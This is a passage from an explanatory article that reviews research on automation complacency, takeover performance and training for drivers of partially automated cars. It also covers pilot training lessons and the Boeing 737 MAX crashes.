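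Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to a sudden event, such as a loud alarm. It often comes with surprise, the slower and more troublesome discovery that events do not match expectations. Casner and colleagues tested something closer to surprise. Without telling the pilots, they disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the control column shook to warn that the aircraft was close to stalling. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

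Seven of the 16 pilots had said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, and they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures. Training probably cannot remove the startle reflex, but people can rehearse the first actions that follow it, and varied exercises may prepare them for surprise better than the same engine failure every six months.

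### Why better automation can make a takeover worse

Suppose someone drives 15,000 km a year with the automation on. If it needs help every 500 km, the driver takes over 30 times a year and has good reason to expect to do so again. If engineers improve it so that it needs help only every 100,000 km, the driver takes over once in almost seven years, with no practice and no recent reminder that the system can fail.

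Nor is it foolish to expect less trouble. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, a person who has seen $n$ successes and no failures should put the chance of failure next time at

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 10 successes this is about 8%, and after 1,000 about 0.1%. The rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and drivers go wrong by assuming the same. Victor and colleagues' participants had watched the car keep its lane and distance for half an hour, but they could learn almost nothing from this about how it would deal with a rubbish bag. Longer use seems to make the problem worse. According to The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024), studies of several partial-automation systems have found that drivers become more likely to disengage the longer they use them.

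Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea to remedies, including training, which can add to the problem they are meant to solve. A course that makes drivers overconfident would be an example.

Better automation may make each takeover more likely to fail, but it can still make driving safer because it reduces the number of takeovers needed per kilometre. Suppose that number falls by 90%. If 28% of takeovers failed before, as in Victor and colleagues' last two experiments, there would be fewer failures per kilometre even if every remaining takeover failed. But if only 1% failed before, a rise to more than 10% would cancel the whole gain. Complacency can therefore undo more of the improvement when people were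 already handling takeovers well.

Automation can also advance by doing more of the job, whether or not it fails less often. Onnasch and colleagues examined this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on tasks such as process control and aviation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, which was higher if the system did more at a given stage of the work or also took over later stages. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They then correlated this ranking with people's results, on a scale from −1 (a perfect inverse relationship) to +1 (a perfect match).

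| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened recovery from failure. The trade-off was sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure, although only two of the six had data on failures. Cars at Levels 2 and 3 are well past the point where automation starts choosing the action.

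The individual experiments disagree more than the averages suggest. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation after failure was −0.84. In Endsley and Kaber's later *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), it was about zero, and situation awareness improved with more automation. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and the rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size. In an exchange with another researcher about the meta-analysis, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, arguing that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. The objection is weaker for a driver who has to steer around a rubbish bag than for a control-room crew diagnosing a fault in a large plant.

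### Poor monitors or a poor job?

Ordinary driving consists largely of monitoring, and people do it rather well. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish figure of 39 million km driven for each crash that kills or seriously injures someone. Much of that distance contains no hazard, and other road users correct some mistakes, but drivers who could not monitor would crash far more often. Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Countering the Vigilance Decrement*, call people "notoriously bad" at monitoring over long periods, but this weakness seems to apply to passive monitoring, where people watch a system that seldom needs them, and to come partly from the task itself. According to Casner and Schooler, Mackie objected in 1987 that people outside the laboratory seldom have to sit and stare.

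Some of the best support for this comes from Casner and colleagues' simulator study, in which pilots' minds wandered less when they had more to do. Asked at intervals what they were thinking about, the same pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7% when flying by hand without it. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers reacted to hazards later and with less time to spare when the automation was on. When driving manually, most of them acted before the hazard became urgent.

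Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment fits less well. When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was, which is good evidence against the idea that people are bad monitors in general. But the most passive version of the task also produced the best monitoring. Detection suffered when participants had other work to do while the monitoring seemed to be automated. In the Rice follow-up, by contrast, participants had the road to watch and still got worse within 40 minutes. Judging whether a stopped car is dangerous may be more tiring than spotting a faulty gauge, so passivity probably matters most when the monitoring is long and difficult.

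The evidence from partial automation in cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found many more glances away from the road with the automation on while others did not, and that findings on workload conflict too. Differences in the task, the system and the driver's experience explain this variation more easily than a fixed human inability would.

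The crashes in Victor and colleagues' study are a problem for both sides, because the drivers who hit the bag were monitoring, saw it, and left the car to deal with it. Making the job more active might have helped, but only if it also settled who was supposed to steer. de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have studied an arrangement that settles this by reversing the roles. The person drives throughout, and the automation steps in only when an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. This removes the long spells of passive watching and keeps the driver in practice, but it gives up the rest from driving that many people want from automation.

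## What training does for drivers

When automation does most of the driving, training has to provide the practice and wariness that drivers used to get from everyday driving. Driver courses differ in what they try to change.

| What the course tries to change | What a session consists of |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's limits | A manual, slides or a video on the roads, weather and objects the system cannot handle, sometimes with a quiz |
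| Attitude and trust | Crash cases and an explanation of what the driver remains responsible for |
| Takeover routine | A fixed order of checks and actions, which the driver learns and may then rehearse |
| Exposure to failures | Takeover requests or system limits that the driver meets in a simulator or a series of pictures |

Most courses mix these ingredients, so a good result seldom reveals which one worked.

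### Knowledge, attitude and practice compared

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 48 newly licensed drivers into three groups of 16. The drivers were 22 years old on average, and none had used driver-assistance systems before. The baseline group learned only how to operate the automation. The knowledge-and-attitude group also discussed recent crashes and learned what Level 3 automation cannot do, how a demanding task slows the switch back to driving, and how Chinese law assigns liability when a driver fails to respond.

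The practice group did all of this and then learned the takeover as a sequence. They had to stop the other task and scan the key areas of the scene, then switch off the automation with the wheel, the brake or a button, and then watch the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. They rehearsed the sequence in four simulated takeovers, with feedback on speed and accuracy after each.

In the test, everyone drove in a simulator on a road with a 120 km/h limit while doing sums or a memory task on a screen. Four times, a voice told them to take over because roadworks or thick fog was 6 or 10 seconds ahead.

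| Outcome | Knowledge and attitude, compared with baseline | Effect of adding practice |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | Sooner | No clear difference |
| Takeover time | 0.85 s shorter | No clear difference |
| Time spent looking at the task screen before the request | 14.6 percentage points less | 8.2 points less (borderline) |
| Time spent looking at the mirrors before the request | No clear difference | 0.3 points more |
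| Workload, on a 20-point scale | No clear difference | 1.6 points lower |

The whole gain in takeover speed came from knowledge and attitude. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in 0.85 seconds, a useful distance. But both trained groups had also spent less time looking at the task screen before the request. They may have taken over sooner because they were already partly watching the road, rather than because they had become better at switching back to it. That would still make them safer, but they would give up some of the freedom to look away that Level 3 is meant to offer.

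Practice mainly changed where drivers looked, and some of those changes were tiny. Drivers spent an extra 0.3% of the time looking at the mirrors, or about a fifth of a second per minute. The practice group also kept 0.11 metres closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group. The paper concludes that practice improved lane-keeping more than knowledge and attitude alone, but its statistical comparison found no significant difference between those two groups. The results for the size of the area drivers scanned are inconsistent. The practice group exceeded the knowledge-and-attitude group by 0.21 units, and that group exceeded the baseline group by 0.19, so the practice group should have exceeded the baseline group by 0.40, but the reported difference is only 0.10.

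That experiment combined training on knowledge and attitude. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) compared the two in a simulated Level 2 car that reminded drivers to watch the road. One group learned about the system's limitations, another learned about the driver's responsibility, and a third had no training. Both the responsibility group and the untrained group took over sooner than the limitations group. Learning about limitations may therefore delay takeovers, perhaps because drivers stop to consider whether the event is one they learned about.

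Responsibility training improved attention. When there were no signs of trouble on the road, drivers who received it made fewer glances of three seconds or longer at another task than drivers in either of the other groups. DeGuzman (2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the simulator study, calls this preliminary support for the approach. The two experiments together suggest that the attitude lessons helped Wang and colleagues' drivers more than the facts about the system did, although neither experiment tested this directly.

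### Meeting a takeover request for the first time

Since a driver's first takeover tends to be the slowest, a course could let people make it somewhere safe. Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017), in *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust*, tested this in a simulator. Before the drive, one group read or heard a description of takeover requests, one experienced them, one had both, and one had neither. Each driver then went through two takeovers. Familiarisation helped more in the first than in the second, by which time even the unprepared drivers had been through one.

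All 48 participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment, including the baseline group, had already experienced one takeover request in a practice drive. The experiment therefore probably understates how much training could help a car owner who has never heard a takeover alarm.

People with no familiarisation trusted the automation most, both before and after using it. Trust rose in every group during the drive, so any caution a course instils may wear off as the car keeps working. Wang and colleagues found no difference in trust between their groups, even though the trained drivers behaved more carefully, so asking drivers how much they trust a car is evidently a poor substitute for observing what they do in it.

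### Teaching drivers to look before they act

In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) developed a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". Drivers first check themselves, then look for hazards and check all the mirrors and the blind spot. Next they assess their position, the road, the situation and their next step, and only then take the controls.

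The researchers tested the routine in a simulator with 24 drivers. Some learned it from narrated, interactive slides, which also explained the levels of automation and included an expert's commentary on a traffic scene. The others read a manual modelled on one for a car already on sale. Each driver then had another task to do during 10 minutes of automated driving, received 60 seconds' notice to prepare, and took over before leaving a dual carriageway.

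| Measure | CHAT training | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving and the handoff | 47 | 16.8 |
| First look at the road after the notice | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Other task completely abandoned | 9.1 s | 32.5 s |
| Drivers who noticed a car following too closely | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Time spent preparing to change lane | 4.3 s | 2.3 s |

The number of mirror checks mainly shows that people followed instructions. Noticing the tailgating car is better evidence, because the checks are meant to find such hazards. Yet the two groups did not differ in how well they controlled the car afterwards. Shaw and colleagues point out that the course taught no vehicle-control skills and that the takeover was undemanding.

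CHAT looks best suited to planned handoffs. Even the trained drivers waited 7.3 seconds before their first look at the road, which is longer than many experiments give drivers to take over. They knew they had a minute, so they could probably have been much faster. But eight checks and assessments take time, and a driver who completes them all before braking for a stationary lorry could do worse than one without CHAT training. An emergency version would need to teach drivers which checks to skip.

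*Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Yao, 2021), a doctoral thesis from the University of Tsukuba, tested a shorter routine in more urgent situations. Yao taught drivers to calm down, check the traffic carefully, and take over safely and smoothly. The study split 45 participants, aged 19 to 58, evenly into three groups. One had a training session on each of three days, another had all three sessions on one day, and the third had none. All played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car until it signalled them to take over for roadworks, a broken-down car or a vehicle cutting in.

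Training had no significant effect on takeover time, and spreading out the sessions made no clear difference. Trained drivers wandered less in their lane than they had before training, but untrained drivers also improved, presumably because everyone had already met the same three situations in an earlier test.

Yao's experiment does not establish that training made drivers steer more smoothly, although Yao credits it with doing so. The trained groups turned the wheel less sharply on average than the untrained group, but that average includes the test before the training. If training had caused the difference, the gap between the groups should have widened afterwards, and it did not widen significantly (p = 0.47). Yao acknowledges that learning from repeated tests may have hidden the benefit of training. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest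 improvement.

### Deciding to take over without a request

A Level 2 car may give no warning, so its driver has to recognise situations that the system cannot handle. Roberts and Ebadi built a course to teach this at the University of Massachusetts and described it in *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails* (2020). They call its method "3M", for mistakes, mentoring and mastery. Learners see a road scene as seven still pictures, each lasting two seconds, and click a button when they think they need to take over. After a mistake, the program explains the reason and shows the scene again, allowing up to three attempts per scene.

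Half of the 14 scenes required a takeover, for example because of worn lane markings, a cyclist crossing the road or an oversized lorry. The other half did not, which kept people from clicking every time.

Roberts and Ebadi randomly assigned 36 people, mostly in their early twenties, to this course, to the relevant pages of an owner's manual, or to a placebo course on features such as parking sensors. The manual and placebo groups also took a quiz, to make sure they paid attention. All of them then drove through ten simulated scenes, seven of which required a takeover. The 3M group took over successfully in 92% of these cases, compared with 27% for the manual group and 24% for the placebo group. None of them took over in the three scenes without hazards.

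This is the largest effect in the research on driver training, but the test closely followed the course. The descriptions of the oversized lorry are almost identical in both, and both included a construction zone. The course also taught people the researchers' own rule for when a takeover is necessary. Someone from the manual group who saw the cyclist, kept watching and let the car continue may have been marked as failing without ever being in danger. The scenes without hazards were an easy check for overreaction because they contained nothing that might tempt a nervous driver to intervene. A harder check would have used harmless scenes that resembled dangerous ones.

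Even so, the manual group had just read about the limitations and completed a quiz on them, and still did hardly better than people who had studied parking sensors. Knowing a system's limitations seems to help drivers little until they have practised recognising them on the road. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles through Hazard Perception* (2024), a simulator study of novice Level 2 drivers, similarly found that adding lessons in spotting hazards to lessons on the system's limitations improved takeovers in hazardous traffic.

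It is much less clear whether any of these courses prevents collisions. Wang and colleagues, Yao, and Roberts and Ebadi measured reactions, glances, steering or decisions to take over, and did not report crashes as an outcome. Victor and colleagues counted collisions on their Swedish test track, where 28% of drivers (21 of 76) crashed despite explicit instruction on the system's limits. If the same share of untrained drivers crashed in a new test, researchers would need roughly 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a course that halved that rate. The experiments described here had about 12 to 16 people per group.

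### Retention and transfer to real cars

Drivers need their training to work long after the lesson, in situations it did not cover, and when they are not expecting trouble. The experiments tested them under much easier conditions.

| Experiment | Time between training and test | Resemblance to the training | What drivers could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | Simulated takeovers, as in the practice sessions | They knew that a request could come for roadworks or fog |
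| Shaw and colleagues | None (same visit) | The kind of handoff the routine was written for | They had 60 seconds' notice |
| Yao | Same day, then one week | New situations, but the same three in every test | They had met each situation before the training |
| Roberts and Ebadi | None (same visit) | Mostly the same types of scene | They got no request, but had just learned when to take over |

Yao's retest after a week is the longest follow-up among these studies. The trained drivers kept their improvement, but the untrained drivers also kept theirs, so the retest provides little evidence about how long the effects of training last.

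An earlier simulator study by the Nottingham group, which Shaw and colleagues describe, suggests that some skills will fade sooner than others. Drivers used a simulated Level 3 car for their daily commute for a week. At first they controlled the car poorly just after the handoff, but they generally improved with experience. However, they made less and less effort to check their surroundings, and stayed with their phones or other tasks for longer each day. Everyday use may therefore maintain drivers' handling skills but undo the habit of checking their surroundings, which is what CHAT and the Japanese routine mainly teach. Refresher courses would help most if they focused on that habit.

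DeGuzman and Donmez included events that the training had covered and others that it had not, which gives some evidence on whether training transfers to new situations. They found extra benefits for the covered events. For example, drivers spent more time looking at early signs of trouble. Some of what people learn is therefore tied to particular examples, and a course built around roadworks may be of limited help when a lorry sheds its load.

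Evidence from real cars is scarce. In experiments described by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), an American research charity, some participants practised with the automation in a real car on a closed course, but were then tested in a simulator. The best sign that attention training can carry over to the road comes from ordinary cars. In a field study by Pradhan and colleagues (2011), cited by Wang and colleagues, novice drivers trained to avoid long glances inside the car made glances of at least 2.5 seconds in 42% of the situations studied, compared with 60% for drivers who had taken a placebo course. However, drivers of ordinary cars are constantly reminded why looking away is dangerous, and automation removes most of those reminders.

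Repeated takeovers on real roads seem to make drivers faster at taking control. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite two studies in which takeover times fell over several rides. They also cite a study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal driving. On real roads, as in the simulator, faster takeovers may therefore hide how slowly drivers' attention returns.

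### Reaching owners, borrowers and renters

Carmakers cannot require drivers to train in a simulator, as airlines can with their pilots, and adults in the United States rarely have to take lessons once licensed. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) brings together evidence on how many drivers miss out on training. In one set of focus groups, more than 75% of participants had received some instruction on their car's automation from a dealer, but fewer than 17% described it as formal. People often buy used cars without going through a dealer, and owners of used cars are less able to explain what the systems do. In about two-fifths of the vehicles in fatal crashes, the driver was not the registered owner.

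Most people learn by trial and error rather than through formal instruction. Greatbatch and colleagues cite a study in which six months of using a system improved drivers' understanding of it, but people who had received brief formal instruction still understood it better. The study measured knowledge, which by itself seems to do little to improve takeovers, but the results do show that experience does not reliably make up for missing instruction.

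An in-car tutorial could reach everyone who sits behind the wheel. To test whether people would use one, Greatbatch and colleagues invited 61 drivers to try an electric Ford on a 107-mile trip in Virginia. The drivers thought the study was about the car. The researchers asked them to use its Level 2 system and mentioned that training was available, but did not tell them to take it. Everyone had a short booklet. Thirty people could also watch a video while parked, and the other 31 could listen to six short spoken messages on quiet stretches of road, pressing a button to play, postpone or decline them.

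Of those offered the spoken messages, 87% said they used them, compared with 63% for the video and 56% for the booklet. Recordings from the car showed that 23 of the 31 (74%) listened to all six messages. These were volunteers on a supervised trip, so ordinary owners would probably be less diligent. A course's benefit still depends heavily on uptake. If a course halved takeover failures among drivers who completed it, it would prevent 37% of all failures with a 74% completion rate, but only about 8% with a 17% rate. That optimistically assumes that people who skip the course are no worse at takeovers than those who take it.

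The spoken messages lasted about three minutes in total and explained what the system does, how to switch it on and what its limits are. This kind of content has performed worst in tests of takeovers. Greatbatch and colleagues did not measure whether the messages made anyone safer, but they found that drivers offered the messages used the automation for 74% of the outward journey, compared with 55% for those offered the video. More use means more occasions when drivers may need to take over, so a tutorial could raise the number of failures unless it also made each takeover more likely to succeed.

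Practice is harder to provide in a car on a public road. The 3M course runs in ordinary presentation software, so a dealer or driving school could offer it cheaply, and Roberts and Ebadi suggest adapting it for virtual reality or for use inside the vehicle. Drivers can practice the decision to take over with still pictures, but they also have to put down a phone, find the pedals and steer. They could rehearse those movements at a dealership, using a virtual-reality headset with a wheel and pedals. Dealers may struggle to fill the sessions, however, because the owners in Greatbatch and colleagues' focus groups rejected a personal demonstration and wanted something they could use at their own pace.

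Software updates can also make a driver's training outdated by changing what the car can do. A carmaker can revise an in-car tutorial in the same update, but not a printed manual or a dealer session the owner has already attended. Lessons about responsibility and routines for checking the road should also stay valid longer than lists of things the system cannot detect. But even a routine needs revision if an update changes the warning sound or how the driver switches the automation off.

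Governments could make training compulsory. According to Wang and colleagues, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 that require carmakers to provide training for users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems, but this does not ensure that someone who borrows the car has learned anything. Rental customers might be willing to take training, since about two-thirds to three-quarters of the drivers in the Virginia study said they would use it in a hired car, though they might not do so in practice.

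A licence test would reach every new driver but hardly any existing drivers. It would also require examiners to agree on what a competent user does. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explored this with eight professionals who train driving examiners in the Netherlands. Each sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden driver in front imitated a Level 3 system in real traffic jams. The participants voiced their thoughts during the drive.

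The experts looked around as soon as a takeover request came, wanted to know its cause, and sometimes intervened before the system asked. They also kept supervising the car after being told they could look away. A test based on their behaviour would require Level 2 vigilance from people using a Level 3 system. They tried the system in a single session of two to three hours, so their alertness is weak evidence of how owners behave after months of uneventful use.

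## What pilot training achieved and whether drivers can follow

Airline pilots had to adapt to automation about forty years before drivers did, and flying has since become far safer. Stephen Casner, the NASA psychologist who led the Boeing 747 study of fading skills, and the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins attribute much of that improvement to training and want drivers to receive the same kind. Their argument is probably the best case for training drivers, because it draws on decades of real flights rather than simulator tests with a few dozen volunteers.

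### The argument from falling crash rates

Airlines automated to prevent familiar kinds of crash. In 1974 the FAA made them install a system that warns of rising ground, and in 1993 one that detects other aircraft nearby. By 1983 autopilots could follow large parts of a planned route. But the software sometimes surprised pilots, and some crews began to treat warnings as their main check on the aircraft. In 1988 a crew who had been chatting before take-off forgot to set the wing flaps. The system that should have warned them was not working, and 14 people died.

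The industry first responded with longer manuals. A Boeing 727 manual had 342 pages in 1970, and a recent Airbus A320 manual has about 2,700. Researchers then worked with pilots to find out what pilots needed to know, and airlines taught it. Casner and Hutchins propose corresponding standards for drivers.

| Subject | What airlines taught pilots | What drivers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The automation | Simple models of how it works | What each function does, how to tell whether it is on, and what can block its sensors, such as mud or a bumper sticker |
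| The person | How attention drifts and how people react to alarms | Vigilance drops within about 15 to 20 minutes, and people overestimate their ability to take over |
| The shared task | How to work as a team with the automation, and when to turn it off | The driver remains responsible, and should decide before setting off when to use the automation |

Some of these lessons are counterintuitive. Automation makes a tired driver's attention drift further, so drowsiness is a reason to leave it off, even though letting the car drive might seem safer.

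The evidence that such training works is mainly that the crash rate fell as airlines adopted it. The American crash rate had already fallen steeply in the 1960s, which Casner and Hutchins attribute to jet engines and radar, and then levelled off. It stayed flat from 1983 to 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet. It reached its present low level only around the turn of the century, as airlines built the research on automation into their training.

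This supports training drivers only if automation alone did not cause the improvement and nothing else that could explain it changed at the same time. The lessons must also work for people who drive alone and with much less preparation than pilots.

The flat years are reasonable evidence that automation was not the sole cause, although automation's benefits may have taken time to appear. The claim that nothing else changed is harder to accept, because airlines were fitting a better terrain warning system in the later period, when Casner and Hutchins say cockpits changed little. The system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so it alerts the crew earlier. Kathy Abbott, the FAA's chief adviser on cockpit human factors, told the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation that design, training and operations had all seen major improvements, but that crews still had trouble with the systems.

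The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) proposed 11 changes to training, operations and design to prevent accidents in which crews lose track of the aircraft's attitude or energy. It predicted that they would cut the risk by about 70% by 2018. Because the forecast covers all 11 changes together, it would not show how much training contributed even if it came true.

Having two pilots cannot explain the fall in crashes, because airliners already had at least two. But the training may have worked only because there was a second pilot. For example, airlines renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and taught that person to watch more actively. A driver who is alone has nobody to fill that role.

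Larger claims for training have even weaker support. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a study of trainee pilots, credits training with a fall from 40 fatal accidents per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period. But that fall also reflects the gains from jets and radar. A fairer test would compare airlines that flew the same aircraft but introduced the training in different years.

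The record of driver education is less encouraging. Casner and Hutchins acknowledge that American teenagers who took driving classes seemed to crash about as often as those who did not. They argue that most teenage crashes come from aggressive driving or alcohol, whereas a short demonstration can show someone that automation needs watching. They also concede that reminding drivers about the limits of their attention has not worked well.

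### Practising the unexpected

It is hard to tell from crash statistics which kind of training works, but experiments with pilots can help. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study in which Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 working 747 pilots through simulated emergencies. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

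The pilots had already shown that they knew the right responses, so their difficulty was recognising when to use them. Pilots never practise this recognition in a predictable drill, because they know what is about to happen.

Predictable drills can also teach pilots the wrong response. The FAA's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2022) describes how pilots used to practise responding to an approaching stall, in which the wing loses lift. Often to prepare for a test, they applied full power and tried to lose as little altitude as possible. Instructors now have to reject this technique because it can dangerously prolong the stall. Most stall accidents begin with enough altitude for a safe recovery, so limiting altitude loss was the wrong priority.

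Landman and colleagues (2018) tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged about 8,400 flying hours, flew a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft. All practised 14 short runs with a failed engine or rudder, which took about half an hour. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and repeated near-identical runs. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and the researchers mixed their types of run and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the failure.

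In the main test, pilots flew a full circuit from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine lost most of its power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The stronger left engine then tended to roll and turn the aircraft, and below about 80 knots the other control surfaces could not fully counter this. Adding power, a natural response to slowing down, made the problem worse. Pilots had to land fast, or steeply with little power, and the practice had not taught them either solution.

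| Result | Varied practice (10 pilots) | Predictable practice (10 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 | 2 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 22 s | 21 s |
| Average time to identify a false airspeed reading, in a separate test | 118 s | 136 s |

The difference in landings is large, but its size is very uncertain because each group had only ten pilots. The true success rate could be as low as 55% after varied practice and as high as 56% after predictable practice. Three pilots in the varied group had also briefly lost roll control during practice, which may have taught them something the others didn't learn. The difference remained significant when these three were excluded.

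Varied practice helped pilots apply what they had learned about power and speed to a new problem, but it did not make them faster at recognising the engine failure. The difference between the groups was not significant for the false airspeed reading, which neither had practised. Variety seems to help people apply a particular lesson more flexibly, but the experiment does not show that it makes them better at handling surprises in general. Pilots took the test soon after practising, so the experiment also does not show how long the benefit lasts. Landman, discussing an earlier experiment, told PsyPost (2018) that it was still not very clear how to train pilots for surprises.

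### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Trainees can also learn what to expect of automation by watching it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed results from 23. An automatic aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check everything themselves with extra effort.

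All the students were told that the aid might fail, and half also saw it miss two of the ten faults during training. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80% also missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training.

But the training had only a narrow effect. Later in the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who made the wrong repair had looked at all the information that proved the diagnosis wrong. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which people experienced false diagnoses during training instead. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more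 closely for missed alarms.

People seem to judge each function of a system separately. This may be why the drivers on Volvo's test track still trusted the car to avoid a rubbish bag after the car had drifted out of its lane. A course for drivers would have to show each important kind of failure, but nobody can list them all in advance.

When the aid missed another fault, only 22% of the students without failure training overlooked it. They had learned almost as much from one real failure as the other students had from the training, but on a road that first failure could cause a crash.

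The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent even experts from wrongly following automated advice. Bahner and colleagues' results are compatible with this if "overcome" means eliminate, because their training greatly reduced one kind of error but almost a fifth of the trained students still made it.

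### The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of relying on pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, showed the danger of a design that depends on pilots responding correctly. The plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up further when it was already steeply angled to the airflow. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. A high reading from one of the two sensors that measured the angle could activate it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two other switches.

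Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it immediately and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, so it classed the failure as "major", the second lowest of four levels of severity. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the faulty sensor reading that could cause it. The pilots therefore did not face the other warnings that such a reading would set off.

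Three crews later met the whole failure in flight:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the control column shook throughout to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. After several nose-down movements the captain disconnected the motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew reached their destination by adjusting the stabiliser by hand.
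- On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
- In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the right switches and apparently used them, but the nose was still trimmed down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the flight data suggest, the motor was connected again. MCAS then made another nose-down movement, and all 157 people on board died.

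There is a serious case for blaming the pilots, and part of it comes from the NTSB. Ethiopia's investigators suggested that the crew could not have recovered the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB disagreed, arguing that a crew could have recovered it by managing the event properly under the existing procedures. Flightradar24 reports that France's investigators also saw inadequate actions and poor crew coordination, particularly before MCAS first activated. The first Lion Air crew had survived the same fault, which also supports the case against the pilots.

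Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union, blamed the design. He told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette in *NTSB raises pilot overload issue* (2019) that Boeing had ignored the effects of startle and of so many alerts, and that pilots knew nothing about the system. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in design and certification set the stage for the disaster, but criticises the Ethiopian report for leaving out the pilots' performance.

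The two readings are compatible, because a better crew might have saved the aircraft even if Boeing was wrong to count on one. The NTSB found that all three crews responded differently and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. If nine crews in ten would have responded as assumed, the chance of all three doing otherwise would be one in a thousand. Investigators studied these flights because two of them ended in crashes, so the sample is biased, but it is still hard to see how Boeing could have taken the assumed response for granted.

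The crashes partly show the effect of too little training, since these pilots had never learned about MCAS. But after the Lion Air crash, four months before the Ethiopian one, the FAA had ordered a flight manual revision that described the symptoms and told crews to leave the motor disconnected for the rest of the flight. These written instructions did not prevent the second crash, though simulator practice with all the warnings active might have.

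Training was also not an independent safeguard, because the severity that a manufacturer assigns to a failure determines both how robust the equipment must be and which procedures and training are needed. Overestimating pilots can therefore weaken both the design and the training. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could trigger, that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and that aircraft show crews more clearly which action to take first.

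### What drivers can borrow from pilots

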